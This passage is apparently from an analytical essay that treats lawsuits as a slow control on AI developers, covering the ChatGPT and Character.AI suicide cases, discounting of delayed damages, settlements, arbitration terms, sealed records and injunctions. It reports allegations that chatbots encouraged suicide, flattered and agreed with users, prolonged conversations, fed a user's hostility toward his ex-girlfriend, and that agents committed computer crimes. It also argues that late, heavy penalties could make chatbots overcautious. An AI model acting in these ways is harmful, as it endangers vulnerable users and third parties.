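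Courts can expedite a case, as one did with Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. Even so, about 16 months passed between his request for a preliminary injunction in December 2024 (eWeek, *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI*) and the first day of trial on 27 April 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments*, 2026). Few bereaved families could litigate at that pace against a company with OpenAI's legal budget.

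Discovery is likely to be the slowest stage. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and in January 2026 a judge was still ruling on evidence, ordering the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. In the San Francisco cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath, and search terabytes of records. At two witnesses a week, the questioning alone would take about seven months.

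### What coordination speeds up and slows down

California lets one judge manage similar lawsuits from different counties. The lawyers for seven of the first eight ChatGPT plaintiffs asked for this in November 2025. In their petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they argue that each witness would have to testify only once, and that having one judge decide the common legal questions would avoid the risk of contradictory rulings.

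Coordination also makes a large settlement easier. The judge can choose a few cases for early bellwether trials, which show both sides how juries view the evidence. Claims Journal (2025) notes that the results sometimes prompt settlement talks. The court can then act on dozens of harms at once.

Coordinating the cases makes the first plaintiffs wait for the others. The Raines and the bank representing the estate of Soelberg's mother opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. The Raines had sued more than two months before the next family, so they had the most to lose from a delay. When the court granted the petition on 3 February 2026, it halted all twelve cases until a trial judge took over, and barred motions about discovery or the adequacy of the complaints in the meantime.

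Almost a year after the Raines sued, the court was still settling who would lead the plaintiffs' case. In August Judge Schulman approved four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, and warned them against "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

It is unclear whether the Raines would have reached a jury sooner alone. They would have avoided the halt, but OpenAI could have fought the same legal points, and appealed, in each county. Coordination probably delays the first case but speeds up the average one. That is a mixed result for lawsuits as a control on developers, because the first verdict provides the most new information.

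The federal social media cases give a rough idea of how long the ChatGPT cases might take. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that a court consolidated the social media cases in 2022 and expected to hold the first trials in the summer of 2026. At that pace, the first ChatGPT trial would come around 2030. But the social media litigation involves several companies and thousands of claims, so the 33 ChatGPT cases against one developer could well move faster.

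A California judge also cannot coordinate cases in other courts. Judge Seeborg let the federal Soelberg case continue partly because a ruling in the state case might not settle it. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about the risk of suicide and the risk of violence towards others. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Having so many courts at least raises the chance that one rules early.

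### Releases per case

A developer makes a new decision about safety each time it releases a model. The more models it releases between a harm and the end of the case, the more of these decisions it makes without knowing how the court will rule.

While *Garcia* was pending, Google released three generations of its main model: Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 in November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after the Soelberg deaths, then GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, all before Soelberg's estate filed its complaint. By early October 2026 OpenAI had also launched Astra, which Law360's *OpenAI's 'Astra' Name Causes 'Reverse Confusion,' Co. Says* describes as the company's flagship. These counts leave out smaller models and some intermediate versions.

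| Case | Harm | Complaint | Stage reached | Time since harm | Main models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settlement in principle, January 2026 | 22 months | 3 (Google) |
| *Raine* | April 2025 | August 2025 | No verdict by December 2026 | Almost 20 months | At least 4 (OpenAI) |
| Soelberg, federal case | August 2025 | December 2025 | Judge refuses to pause it, April 2026 | 8 months | At least 3 (OpenAI) |
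| *Benavides* | April 2019 | 2021 | Verdict, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months | Not an AI model case |

A case as long as *Benavides* would cover most of the history of large language models. At the time of the crash, OpenAI's best model was GPT-2, which could write a plausible paragraph but soon became incoherent. The verdict came six days before OpenAI released GPT-5.

An outer loop as slow as litigation works only if the target it sets is still useful when it arrives, and several things make the target less useful in the meantime.

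### Discounting

A company cares less about a dollar it will owe in six years than about one it owes today, because it can use the money until then. If it could earn a return of *r* a year, a payment *D* due in *T* years has a present value of

*D* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

At a discount rate of 15% a year, which is plausible for a fast-growing company, a dollar owed in six years is worth about 43 cents today. A dollar owed in 22 months, the time *Garcia* took, is worth about 77 cents.

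This can reverse a decision about safety. In the earlier example, a $20 million precaution prevented $30 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer that was certain to pay, but only six years later, would value the saving at about $13 million and skip the precaution. It would do the same for any delay beyond 2.9 years, or beyond about 2.1 years if the chance of payment is 90%. *Garcia* took slightly less than that, and *Benavides* took almost three times as long.

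Courts in some places add interest for the time before the judgment, which partly offsets the delay. With interest at 7% a year from the date of the harm, a dollar of damages owed in six years would be worth about 65 cents to the developer today. The developer also pays its own lawyers from the start of the case. But the managers who approved the release may leave long before the verdict, and a verdict against the company in 2031 doesn't reduce a bonus paid this year.

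### Growth in exposure

Use of a model can grow quickly while a case is pending. If the number of people exposed to a fault doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold during a 24-month delay. Total exposure over those two years equals about 130 months of use at the original level, compared with 24 if use had stayed flat.

Doubling every six months is faster than ChatGPT's recent growth in users. The plaintiffs' petition puts its weekly users at over 700 million in August 2025, more than 200 million above OpenAI's figure for March, and JURIST gives 800 million for October. These figures imply a doubling about every ten months. At that rate, exposure would be roughly five times as large after 24 months, and a correction that arrived then would have to cut the harm per user by about four fifths to bring total harm back to its starting level.

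Neither growth rate can last, because even at the slower one, in less than three years ChatGPT would have more users than there are people. But exposure can grow faster than the number of users if each person relies on the model for more or lets it act on its own. The attorneys general are already suing over agents that allegedly committed computer crimes, a danger that barely existed when Garcia's son died.

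Discounting future liability weakens a developer's incentive to correct a problem that is also growing, so the two effects multiply.

### Judgments about withdrawn models

The first eight cases in San Francisco all concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten days after the court ordered coordination. An order to fix GPT-4o's behaviour in ChatGPT would now have no effect.

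A ruling can set a precedent that covers later models, but how far it does depends on what the court decides. If an appeals court holds that a chatbot is a product, or that a developer owes a duty to people its users attack, the holding applies to any future model that works in a broadly similar way. A ruling that OpenAI tested GPT-4o too little in the spring of 2024 would lose relevance much sooner, because both the tests and the dangers have changed since then.

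Rulings about particular features fall in between. The petition objects to ChatGPT's lasting memory of intimate details, its human-like manner, its tendency to agree with users and the ways it prolongs conversations. A developer can carry any of these features into a new model. Mathias Habib's last conversations took place in March and April 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, yet his father makes similar complaints. If a jury found that one of these features made GPT-4o defective, a developer that kept the feature would have trouble dismissing the verdict as relevant only to an old model.

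California courts are also fairly lenient about differences between products when coordinating cases. In 1992 a state appeals court allowed coordination of some 600 breast implant cases involving different makers and designs. Claims over later versions of ChatGPT can therefore probably join those over GPT-4o.

The weakness of the precedent argument is that few cases produce binding precedent. Still, the coordination order names a single appeals court to review the San Francisco cases, and a published decision from that court would bind trial courts throughout California. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the open questions about products and free speech will reach appeals courts before the end of the decade. By then, a developer releasing two main models a year would have released several more while those questions remained open.

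### Why a strong late correction can overshoot

Increasing damages might offset the delay. If a six-year wait reduces the value of a dollar to 43 cents, multiplying damages by 2.3 restores its full value. Control engineers would be wary of this, because a controller that responds strongly to old measurements tends to correct errors that no longer exist.

Suppose a developer's caution falls 10 units short of the right level, and every six months a controller removes half of the shortfall it observes. The shortfall shrinks smoothly if the controller observes its current size, but a controller whose information is a year old keeps increasing the developer's caution after the shortfall is gone.

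| Months since the first correction | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall, current information | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shortfall, information a year old | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −5 |

A negative number means too much caution. The slow controller reaches the right level after a year but is still responding to the old shortfall of 10, so it keeps adding caution. If it tried to remove the whole shortfall in one step, which would work perfectly with current information, the swings would grow larger each time. Removing only a quarter at each step would keep the overshoot below 2 units.

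An overly cautious chatbot might refuse to talk about suicide with anyone, including people who would have gone on to seek help. A huge award for failing to report one dangerous user could lead a company to report thousands of harmless ones to the police. The risk of overcaution is greatest when many courts punish the same past conduct one after another, since each judges the model as it was before the developer changed it.

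Damages need not cause this overshoot. A well-run company would choose safeguards based on the liability it expects from its next model, so an award for a fault it has already repaired gives it no reason to add more. Multiplying damages to offset delay works as intended for such a company, because the company acts on the expected payment in advance. Overshoot comes from managers who react to the last verdict, or from court orders that prescribe a design in detail and then stay in force. The argument for raising damages to make up for slow courts therefore assumes that developers look ahead. If they mostly react to past verdicts, smaller damages paid sooner would work better.

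### Signals that arrive before the judgment

Companies can respond before a verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly a week before the families filed their complaints. The first public response came about four and a half months after the harm in the Raine case and less than three months after it in the Tumbler Ridge case, far less time than a lawsuit usually takes.

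These responses are weak evidence of the courts' influence, however. An apology made before a complaint is filed may have been prompted more by pressure from journalists and politicians than from lawyers, though the company surely expected to be sued. OpenAI says that it works on its safeguards "independent of any litigation". A company being sued has reason to say this, but it may be true, since a teenager's death is bad for business even without a lawsuit.

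A developer also learns less from a complaint than from a judgment. Anyone can make an allegation, and a careful company may face as many as a careless one. The developer learns that a certain kind of harm can lead to a lawsuit, but not how much care would have been enough to win. An early ruling is more useful than a complaint. The one in *Garcia* came 15 months after the death and showed other companies which kinds of claim could survive a motion to dismiss.

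Even without a verdict, each complaint has a legal effect because it makes later harm of the same kind easier to foresee. Mathias Habib died almost eight months after the Raines publicly accused ChatGPT of encouraging their son's suicide. OpenAI can still deny that ChatGPT caused Habib's death, or argue that its precautions were reasonable, but it can hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger. The complaints, which grew from one in August 2025 to 33 coordinated cases by December 2026, therefore raise the expected cost of releasing a later model with the same fault.

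That cost still depends on the belief that some plaintiffs will eventually win. If the California courts decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and juries then reject the remaining negligence claims, developers will have less reason to fear new complaints, however quickly plaintiffs file them.

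## What settlements, arbitration clauses and sealed records hide

Information that a lawsuit reveals about a developer may never reach people outside the case. Most cases settle privately, some go to an arbitrator, and confidentiality orders cover much of what the two sides exchange. The developer still learns what went wrong and knows what it paid, but its rivals, its users and the next victim's lawyer often learn almost nothing.

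### What discovery can bring out

The General Motors ignition switch case shows how much discovery in a lawsuit can reveal. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power. The federal car-safety agency twice looked at crashes involving the Cobalt and declined to open a formal investigation. An engineer working for a lawyer for Melton's parents compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing the part number. In 2013, the GM engineer responsible for the switch denied under oath knowing of any change. GM settled confidentially that September and began recalling cars the following February. A compensation fund later attributed 124 deaths to the switch.

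For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would include employees' warnings and the messages in which managers decided whether to release it. The families in San Francisco say, for example, that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market, and the company's own records are the best evidence of whether it did.

Discovery has already exposed one frontier developer's conduct in detail. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the books Anthropic used to train its model, Claude. A public ruling in June 2025 set out what the evidence showed, including that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

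As a sensor, though, discovery works only while a case is open.

### The Character.AI settlements

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle *Garcia* and similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, Axios, 2026) quotes a Florida filing that describes "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims". The court papers gave no sums. According to the article, they also contained no admission of liability, and the families' lawyers declined to comment.

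Both sides have reasons to settle. The families receive money sooner, avoid being cross-examined about their children, and avoid the risk that an appeals court would accept the companies' free-speech defence. The companies avoid a verdict, any punitive damages that come with it, and having their internal messages read aloud in court. They also avoid giving the next plaintiff a figure to ask for. Federal evidence rules generally stop that plaintiff from using the settlement to prove that the companies were at fault.

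The settlements did not resolve the main questions, including whether the chatbot caused Sewell Setzer's death. A settlement cannot set a precedent because it is a contract between the parties and contains no reasoning from a court.

While *Garcia* was open, its filings were useful outside the courtroom. Garcia's written testimony to the US Senate in September 2025 cited a document her lawyers had filed eight days earlier (Garcia, 2025). The settlement stopped the case from producing new evidence.

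A secret settlement can still deter the company that pays it. In the earlier model, it counts towards *q*, the chance that a harm leads to payment, just as a public one would. Lawsuits were one pressure on Character Technologies when it announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, but federal regulators were also investigating by then. Other developers know that the companies paid, but not how much. Axios suggests that expensive settlements could deter companies from offering chatbots to children, but expects no major changes across the industry without new laws.

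### Why the cases that reach judgment are unusual

Only about one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial. In 1984 the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why those cases are a poor sample of all disputes.

Suppose a plaintiff would receive *J* for winning and thinks the chance of winning is *p*. The developer thinks the chance is *d*. A trial would cost them *C*<sub>p</sub> and *C*<sub>d</sub> respectively. The plaintiff will accept any offer above *pJ* − *C*<sub>p</sub>, and the developer will pay anything up to *dJ* + *C*<sub>d</sub>. They have no deal to make, and so go to trial, only if

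(*p* − *d*)*J* > *C*<sub>p</sub> + *C*<sub>d</sub>

If $10 million is at stake and each side would pay $1 million in legal costs, a trial makes sense only if the plaintiff rates their chance of winning over 20 percentage points higher than the developer does. The two sides are most likely to disagree that much when the case is close. If the developer was obviously careless or obviously careful, both sides can see who would win, so they settle or drop the case. Priest and Klein concluded that plaintiffs would win about half of the closest cases whatever the legal standard was, so the success rate at trial is a poor measure of how safely companies behave.

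That result assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. A developer facing dozens of similar claims has more to lose, because losing one case would strengthen all the other claims. The last two columns of this table assume that losing would cost the developer another $20 million in later cases.

| Plaintiff's estimate of winning | Developer's estimate | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the developer pays in a one-off case | Result | Most it pays if it fears later cases | Result |
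|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | $5 million | $6 million | Settle | $16 million | Settle |
| 80% | 50% | $7 million | $6 million | Trial | $16 million | Settle |
| 60% | 10% | $5 million | $2 million | Trial | $4 million | Trial |

A developer that fears later cases therefore settles the dangerous claims and fights the weak ones, so its court record will make it look more careful than it is. The early AI cases fit this pattern. OpenAI fought the *Walters* defamation case to judgment and won, while the companies in *Garcia* settled after losing most of their motion to dismiss. These are only two cases, and defamation differs from wrongful death, but a count of judgments so far would include *Walters* and miss *Garcia*.

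Bellwether trials in San Francisco could give a fairer sample, since a judge has a say in which cases go first. But the parties can still settle a bellwether case just before trial if one of them dislikes its prospects.

### What users agree to

Some disputes never reach a public court because the user agreed to arbitration when opening an account. An arbitrator, who is a private decision-maker, hears the case, usually in private, and the decision binds only the parties. Appeals are very limited. A class-action waiver stops users from suing together, which matters most when each has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

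Frontier developers' consumer terms differ on arbitration and class actions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to arbitrate disputes unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account or of a change to the arbitration terms. Users also give up class actions and jury trials. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) contain neither an arbitration clause nor a class-action waiver. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the Grok chatbot that xAI developed, send disputes to courts in two Texas counties and provide for arbitration only if a court refuses to enforce that choice.

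Arbitration is more common for businesses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* both require it, though Anthropic's consumer terms do not.

| Terms | Where disputes go | Class actions | Limit on what the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Arbitration | Waived | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumers | San Francisco courts | Allowed | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater |
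| Google, consumers | Santa Clara County courts | Allowed | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| SpaceXSI, consumers | Texas courts | Waived | No indirect or punitive damages |
| OpenAI, businesses | Arbitration | Waived | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic, businesses | Arbitration | Waived | 12 months' fees |

People who use Grok inside the social network X accept X's terms instead. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the 2026 terms cap liability at $100 per dispute and give users one year to bring federal claims and two years to bring state claims. Short deadlines mostly affect people who are slow to discover what harmed them.

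If courts applied the caps literally, a free user who suffered a serious injury could recover at most $100 or $200 from most of these companies, but courts probably would not do so. Each company limits its liability only as far as the law allows, and California does not enforce limits on damages for deliberate harm. Google's cap excludes gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's consumer cap expressly covers negligence and strict liability. OpenAI's consumer cap covers liability "under these terms", so an injured user could more easily argue that it does not cover a tort claim. The caps should hold up better against a business that lost money, and in those cases they directly weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the loss by reducing what it pays.

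Business contracts can also determine which company pays when a third party is injured. A company that builds an app on an OpenAI model promises to cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues over the app. Suppose a start-up builds a counselling chatbot on the model and a user's family sues both companies. If the start-up can pay, OpenAI may bear little of the loss, even if a court accepts the theory from *Garcia* that the maker of the underlying model is liable. Anthropic's customers make a narrower promise, which covers claims over data they supply and over uses that break Anthropic's rules.

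### Who escapes the clauses

An arbitration clause generally binds only people who agreed to it. The families of people killed at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge are suing over what another person did with ChatGPT, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that its user terms cover them. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI never accepted its terms either.

States differ on whether an arbitration clause accepted by a user binds relatives who sue over the user's death. California courts usually treat a wrongful death claim as the family's own, so the clause does not bind them. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that such a clause does bind the family.

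Minors can usually cancel their contracts, but that does not always keep them out of arbitration. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) reports a case, not involving a chatbot, in which a federal court in California sent a girl's claims to arbitration even though her lawyers had told the company that she was cancelling "all contracts" with it. National Law Review's *Arbitration Unlocked* (2026) describes a similar order in a lawsuit about children's data on Roblox.

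The most direct test of an arbitration clause in a chatbot case came in Texas, where Google and Character Technologies' founders asked a federal court in March 2025 to send a lawsuit over harm to minors to arbitration. They relied on a clause about disputes "between you and Character.AI", according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). The parents replied that a clause "buried" in an app's terms could not bind children. They also complained that they had no practical choice but to let an arbitrator decide that question, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025).

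An arbitrator then found that the claims of one of the children fell outside the arbitration clause, and in October a magistrate judge let them continue in court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). This was about seven months after the companies' request, and the companies agreed to settle less than three months later. Because the finding came from an arbitrator, it does not bind courts that later face the same question.

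Like Google, Microsoft has tried to benefit from another company's arbitration clause. ChatGPT subscribers brought an antitrust case over Microsoft's cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft accuses them of trying to dodge the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*).

Arbitration therefore hides little about deaths and attacks on strangers. It is more likely to hide harm to ordinary adult users, such as someone who loses savings after following bad advice or whose AI agent misspends their money.

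### Mass arbitration

Lawyers have used arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them by signing up thousands of customers and filing a separate claim for each. The company usually has to pay most of the fees for every case, which can cost more than the claims are worth. In 2021 Amazon dropped arbitration from its customer terms after facing about 75,000 demands from users of its Echo speakers.

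OpenAI's terms protect it from much of the cost of mass arbitration. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees per batch. If the company paid $2,000 per case or batch, 5,000 separate cases would cost it $10 million, while the same cases in 100 batches would cost $200,000.

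Batching can also help claimants, because one hearing takes less time than fifty. Courts may refuse to enforce a harsher version, as the Ninth Circuit did in 2024 when it rejected Ticketmaster's mass arbitration rules as unfair to customers. But even a successful mass arbitration reveals little to the public, because its main effect is to make the company pay.

### Protective orders and sealed records

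Even when a case goes through court, its evidence can stay private. A protective order restricts what the parties may do with documents they receive in discovery, and a sealing order keeps documents out of the court's public file.

Under federal rules, a judge can issue a protective order for "good cause", such as protecting a trade secret or sparing someone embarrassment. The two sides often agree on a blanket order early in the case. The company can then mark thousands of documents as confidential, and the judge looks at one only if somebody objects. The public has no general right to see discovery material that isn't filed with the court.

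Sealing is harder to justify because the public normally has a right to see what a court relied on. Federal courts in California require "compelling reasons" to seal a document that bears on the merits of a case, but only good cause to seal one attached to a routine discovery dispute. California's state courts, which are handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases, seal a record only if another interest overrides public access, and the order must be no broader than necessary, but this rule does not cover papers filed with discovery motions. An internal safety test is therefore most likely to become public if a lawyer uses it to argue for or against judgment, or shows it to a jury. If the case settles first, the test may stay private indefinitely.

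In earlier product cases, secrecy lasted for years. People injured when Firestone tyres came apart sued during the 1990s, and the company settled many of the cases confidentially. It recalled 6.5 million tyres in August 2000, and federal officials eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Court orders accounted for only part of the secrecy. *The New York Times* reported in 2001 that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed the pattern in 1996, before most of the known deaths, but did not tell regulators because they feared harming their cases.

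Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, settled with Kentucky in 2015. The settlement kept a long deposition of Richard Sackler, a former president of the company, under seal. Journalists obtained and published it in 2019, when other states were already suing Purdue.

In 2019, Reuters examined the 115 largest groups of defective-product cases that federal judges had handled together over two decades. In about half of them, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety, usually without giving a reason. Reuters could not show how many injuries earlier disclosure would have prevented, but the figures suggest that judges often approve secrecy without really applying the legal test for sealing.

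### A settlement that needed a judge's approval

The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement was much more open than the Character.AI settlements because *Bartz* was a class action. A class settlement binds people who never took part in the negotiations, so a federal judge can approve it only after holding a hearing and finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, shows how much court approval of a class action settlement makes public. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, before legal fees. The administrator sent notices to almost 595,000 possible class members. By April 2026, claimants had claimed 91.3% of the books, and the court had received 54 objections or comments. The judge considered and overruled the objections. She also cut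 the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.5 million, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

Other developers could read the price per book and the limits of the settlement. It released Anthropic only from claims over its past copying of the listed books. Class members can still sue over what Claude writes, or over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. A rival considering using pirated books can estimate what that might cost, but nobody can make a similar estimate for the harms in *Garcia*.

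Some filings stayed under seal until January 2026, five months after the parties agreed to settle, and the protective order remains enforceable. The case also closed without setting a precedent for the industry, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

Both sides had strong reasons to settle. Anthropic risked damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion for the whole list, and settled for roughly 2% of that. The authors risked losing at trial or having an appeals court break up the class. Class members still opted out for 1,802 works, and about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out filed new lawsuits, so a court may yet decide some of the same questions.

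Injuries from chatbots will seldom produce a class settlement like the one over Anthropic's copying of books. Anthropic copied every book on the settlement's list in much the same way, but each suicide involves different conversations and a different medical history, so judges are reluctant to treat such cases as a class. Judges usually have to approve a settlement made for a living child, but they can often review the terms in private.

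### The case for confidentiality

Some of this secrecy protects victims. Chat logs can contain a teenager's private thoughts, and a family may want compensation without making the logs public. Four people who say Grok made sexual images of them are suing its developer in San José while fighting to stay anonymous, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

Developers also have legitimate secrets. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards work could help someone defeat them, and a rival could copy an unpublished training method. Protective orders can even improve discovery, because a company has less reason to resist handing over documents if it trusts the other side to keep them private.

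A weaker argument for confidentiality is that it brings victims faster or larger payments. This may well be true, since a company will pay extra for silence, but that silence also keeps future victims, who have no say in the deal, from learning about the danger. The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modelled this in 2005 and found that confidential settlements tend to make products less safe, because customers cannot learn from earlier injuries.

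Interests in confidentiality rarely require hiding everything. A court can remove a victim's name and the details of a safeguard while letting the public see that the developer found a danger in testing before release. Whether to disclose the settlement amount is a harder question, because publishing it would help other developers judge their risk but might also attract weak claims.

### Laws against secrecy

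A few states limit secrecy when public safety is at stake. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 forbids judges to conceal a "public hazard" and makes private agreements that conceal one unenforceable. Public hazards include products that have caused injury and are likely to do so again. Someone could in principle use the act to challenge any part of the *Garcia* settlement that hides safety information. Character Technologies could reply that its chatbot is not a product, or that the danger passed when it barred minors from open-ended chats.

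Since 1990, Texas state courts have presumed that the public may see settlement agreements and discovery material that bear on public health or safety, even if nobody has filed them in court. The presumption does not cover the amount paid, and it did not govern the Character.AI case in Texas because that case was in federal court.

The federal court in South Carolina stopped sealing settlements filed with it in 2002. Joseph Anderson, the judge who promoted the rule, later reported that it had not led to more trials, although critics had warned that companies would refuse to settle. His report is encouraging but limited evidence, because parties can keep an agreement private by not filing it. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a national law that would make judges consider public safety before approving secrecy, but none of these bills has passed.

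None of these laws opens arbitration hearings to the public. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration, so Congress would have to make that change. In 2022, Congress limited arbitration by allowing people with claims of sexual assault or harassment to go to court even if they had agreed to arbitrate.

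## Court orders before harm: injunctions and public nuisance

Courts can sometimes act before a harm, or while it is still going on, instead of ordering payment afterwards. A preliminary injunction orders a party to do something or stop doing it while the case is still undecided. A temporary restraining order is the emergency version and usually lasts only days or weeks. Public nuisance is a legal claim that lets governments seek an end to a danger to the community at large. (Developers go to court for protection too: xAI has tried to block a Minnesota law.)

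A court that issues an order before anyone is hurt is using feedforward control, because it acts on a prediction of harm. Most of the legal rules in this area concern how good that prediction must be.

### The federal test

The US Supreme Court set the test for preliminary injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because sonar can injure whales. The Court held that a plaintiff must show four things:

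- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours it
- the order is in the public interest

A plaintiff who fears a new AI model may fail to show that they are likely to win, because so much of the law is unsettled. Courts still disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot is a product. Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI becoming a for-profit company failed because the judge found that he had not shown he was likely to win, Fortune (2025) reported. The Ninth Circuit is a little more lenient. It accepts "serious questions" about who should win if a wrong decision would harm the plaintiff far more than the defendant.

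Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot compensate for, such as death. Lost income normally does not qualify. In March 2026 a Vermont man asked a court to stop OpenAI from updating its software, because he believed the update would destroy four autonomous beings he had met in it. The judge refused the same day. According to Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026), the man could not sue on behalf of the supposed beings, and his own loss appeared to be a stream of income.

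For a catastrophe the difficulty is the word "likely". The lower courts in *Winter* had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court said that was too lenient. An older formula shows how much this matters. In 1986 the federal appeals judge Richard Posner proposed granting a preliminary injunction if

*P* × *H*<sub>p</sub> > (1 − *P*) × *H*<sub>d</sub>

where *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, *H*<sub>p</sub> is the harm the plaintiff would suffer without the order, and *H*<sub>d</sub> is the harm the order would do to the defendant. Each side of the formula is the expected cost of a mistake. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm before the trial, so that *H*<sub>p</sub> is $1 billion on average. Delay would cost the developer $300 million, and the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning. Wrongly refusing the order then has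 an expected cost of $600 million, and wrongly granting it $120 million. Posner's formula clearly favours the order. Under *Winter* the plaintiff would probably lose, because a 1% chance of harm is not a likely harm.

The last two parts of the test would give a developer more arguments. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits on the navy's sonar without deciding whether the whales were likely to suffer, because it thought the navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to them. A developer would surely argue that a pause would help China, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

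### Standing and ripeness

A plaintiff in a federal court also needs standing, which requires an injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A future injury counts only if it is imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it has accepted a "substantial risk" in some cases. The Court also held in *Clapper* that people cannot give themselves standing by spending money to guard against a speculative danger. Someone who fears that the next model will help terrorists make a biological weapon shares that fear with everyone else, and the injury depends on what several strangers decide to do.

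Under the ripeness doctrine, courts do not decide disputes about events that may never happen. While a model is still in training, its developer can argue that a lawsuit is premature because the safeguards are unfinished. After release, a lawsuit may come too late. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. The best time to sue would be in the days between the final safety tests and the release, but usually only people inside the company know when those are.

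State courts have their own rules on both points, and some are much easier to satisfy.

### *Doe v. OpenAI*

A San Francisco judge took only four days to act in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a case about a single ChatGPT user. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) alleges that the man became convinced, after months of heavy use, that he had cured sleep apnea, and that ChatGPT also encouraged him to see his ex-girlfriend as manipulative. According to the application, he used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

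In August 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and the company shut it down. OpenAI rejected his appeal, then reversed its decision the next day and apologised. In November the woman reported him as her stalker. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026 over bomb threats and an assault. On 8 April a court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental hospital.

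She sued on 9 April, and her lawyers' application for a restraining order is dated the next day. They asked the court to make OpenAI:

- keep the man off ChatGPT and its other products
- make sure he had not opened new accounts
- tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT again
- warn the police and other potential victims if it had reason to think he was a threat
- preserve his chat logs and account records and give them to her

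California's test is easier to meet than the federal one. A judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before the case is decided, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. The woman's lawyers relied mainly on negligence. They argued that she was in immediate danger and that closing one account would not harm OpenAI.

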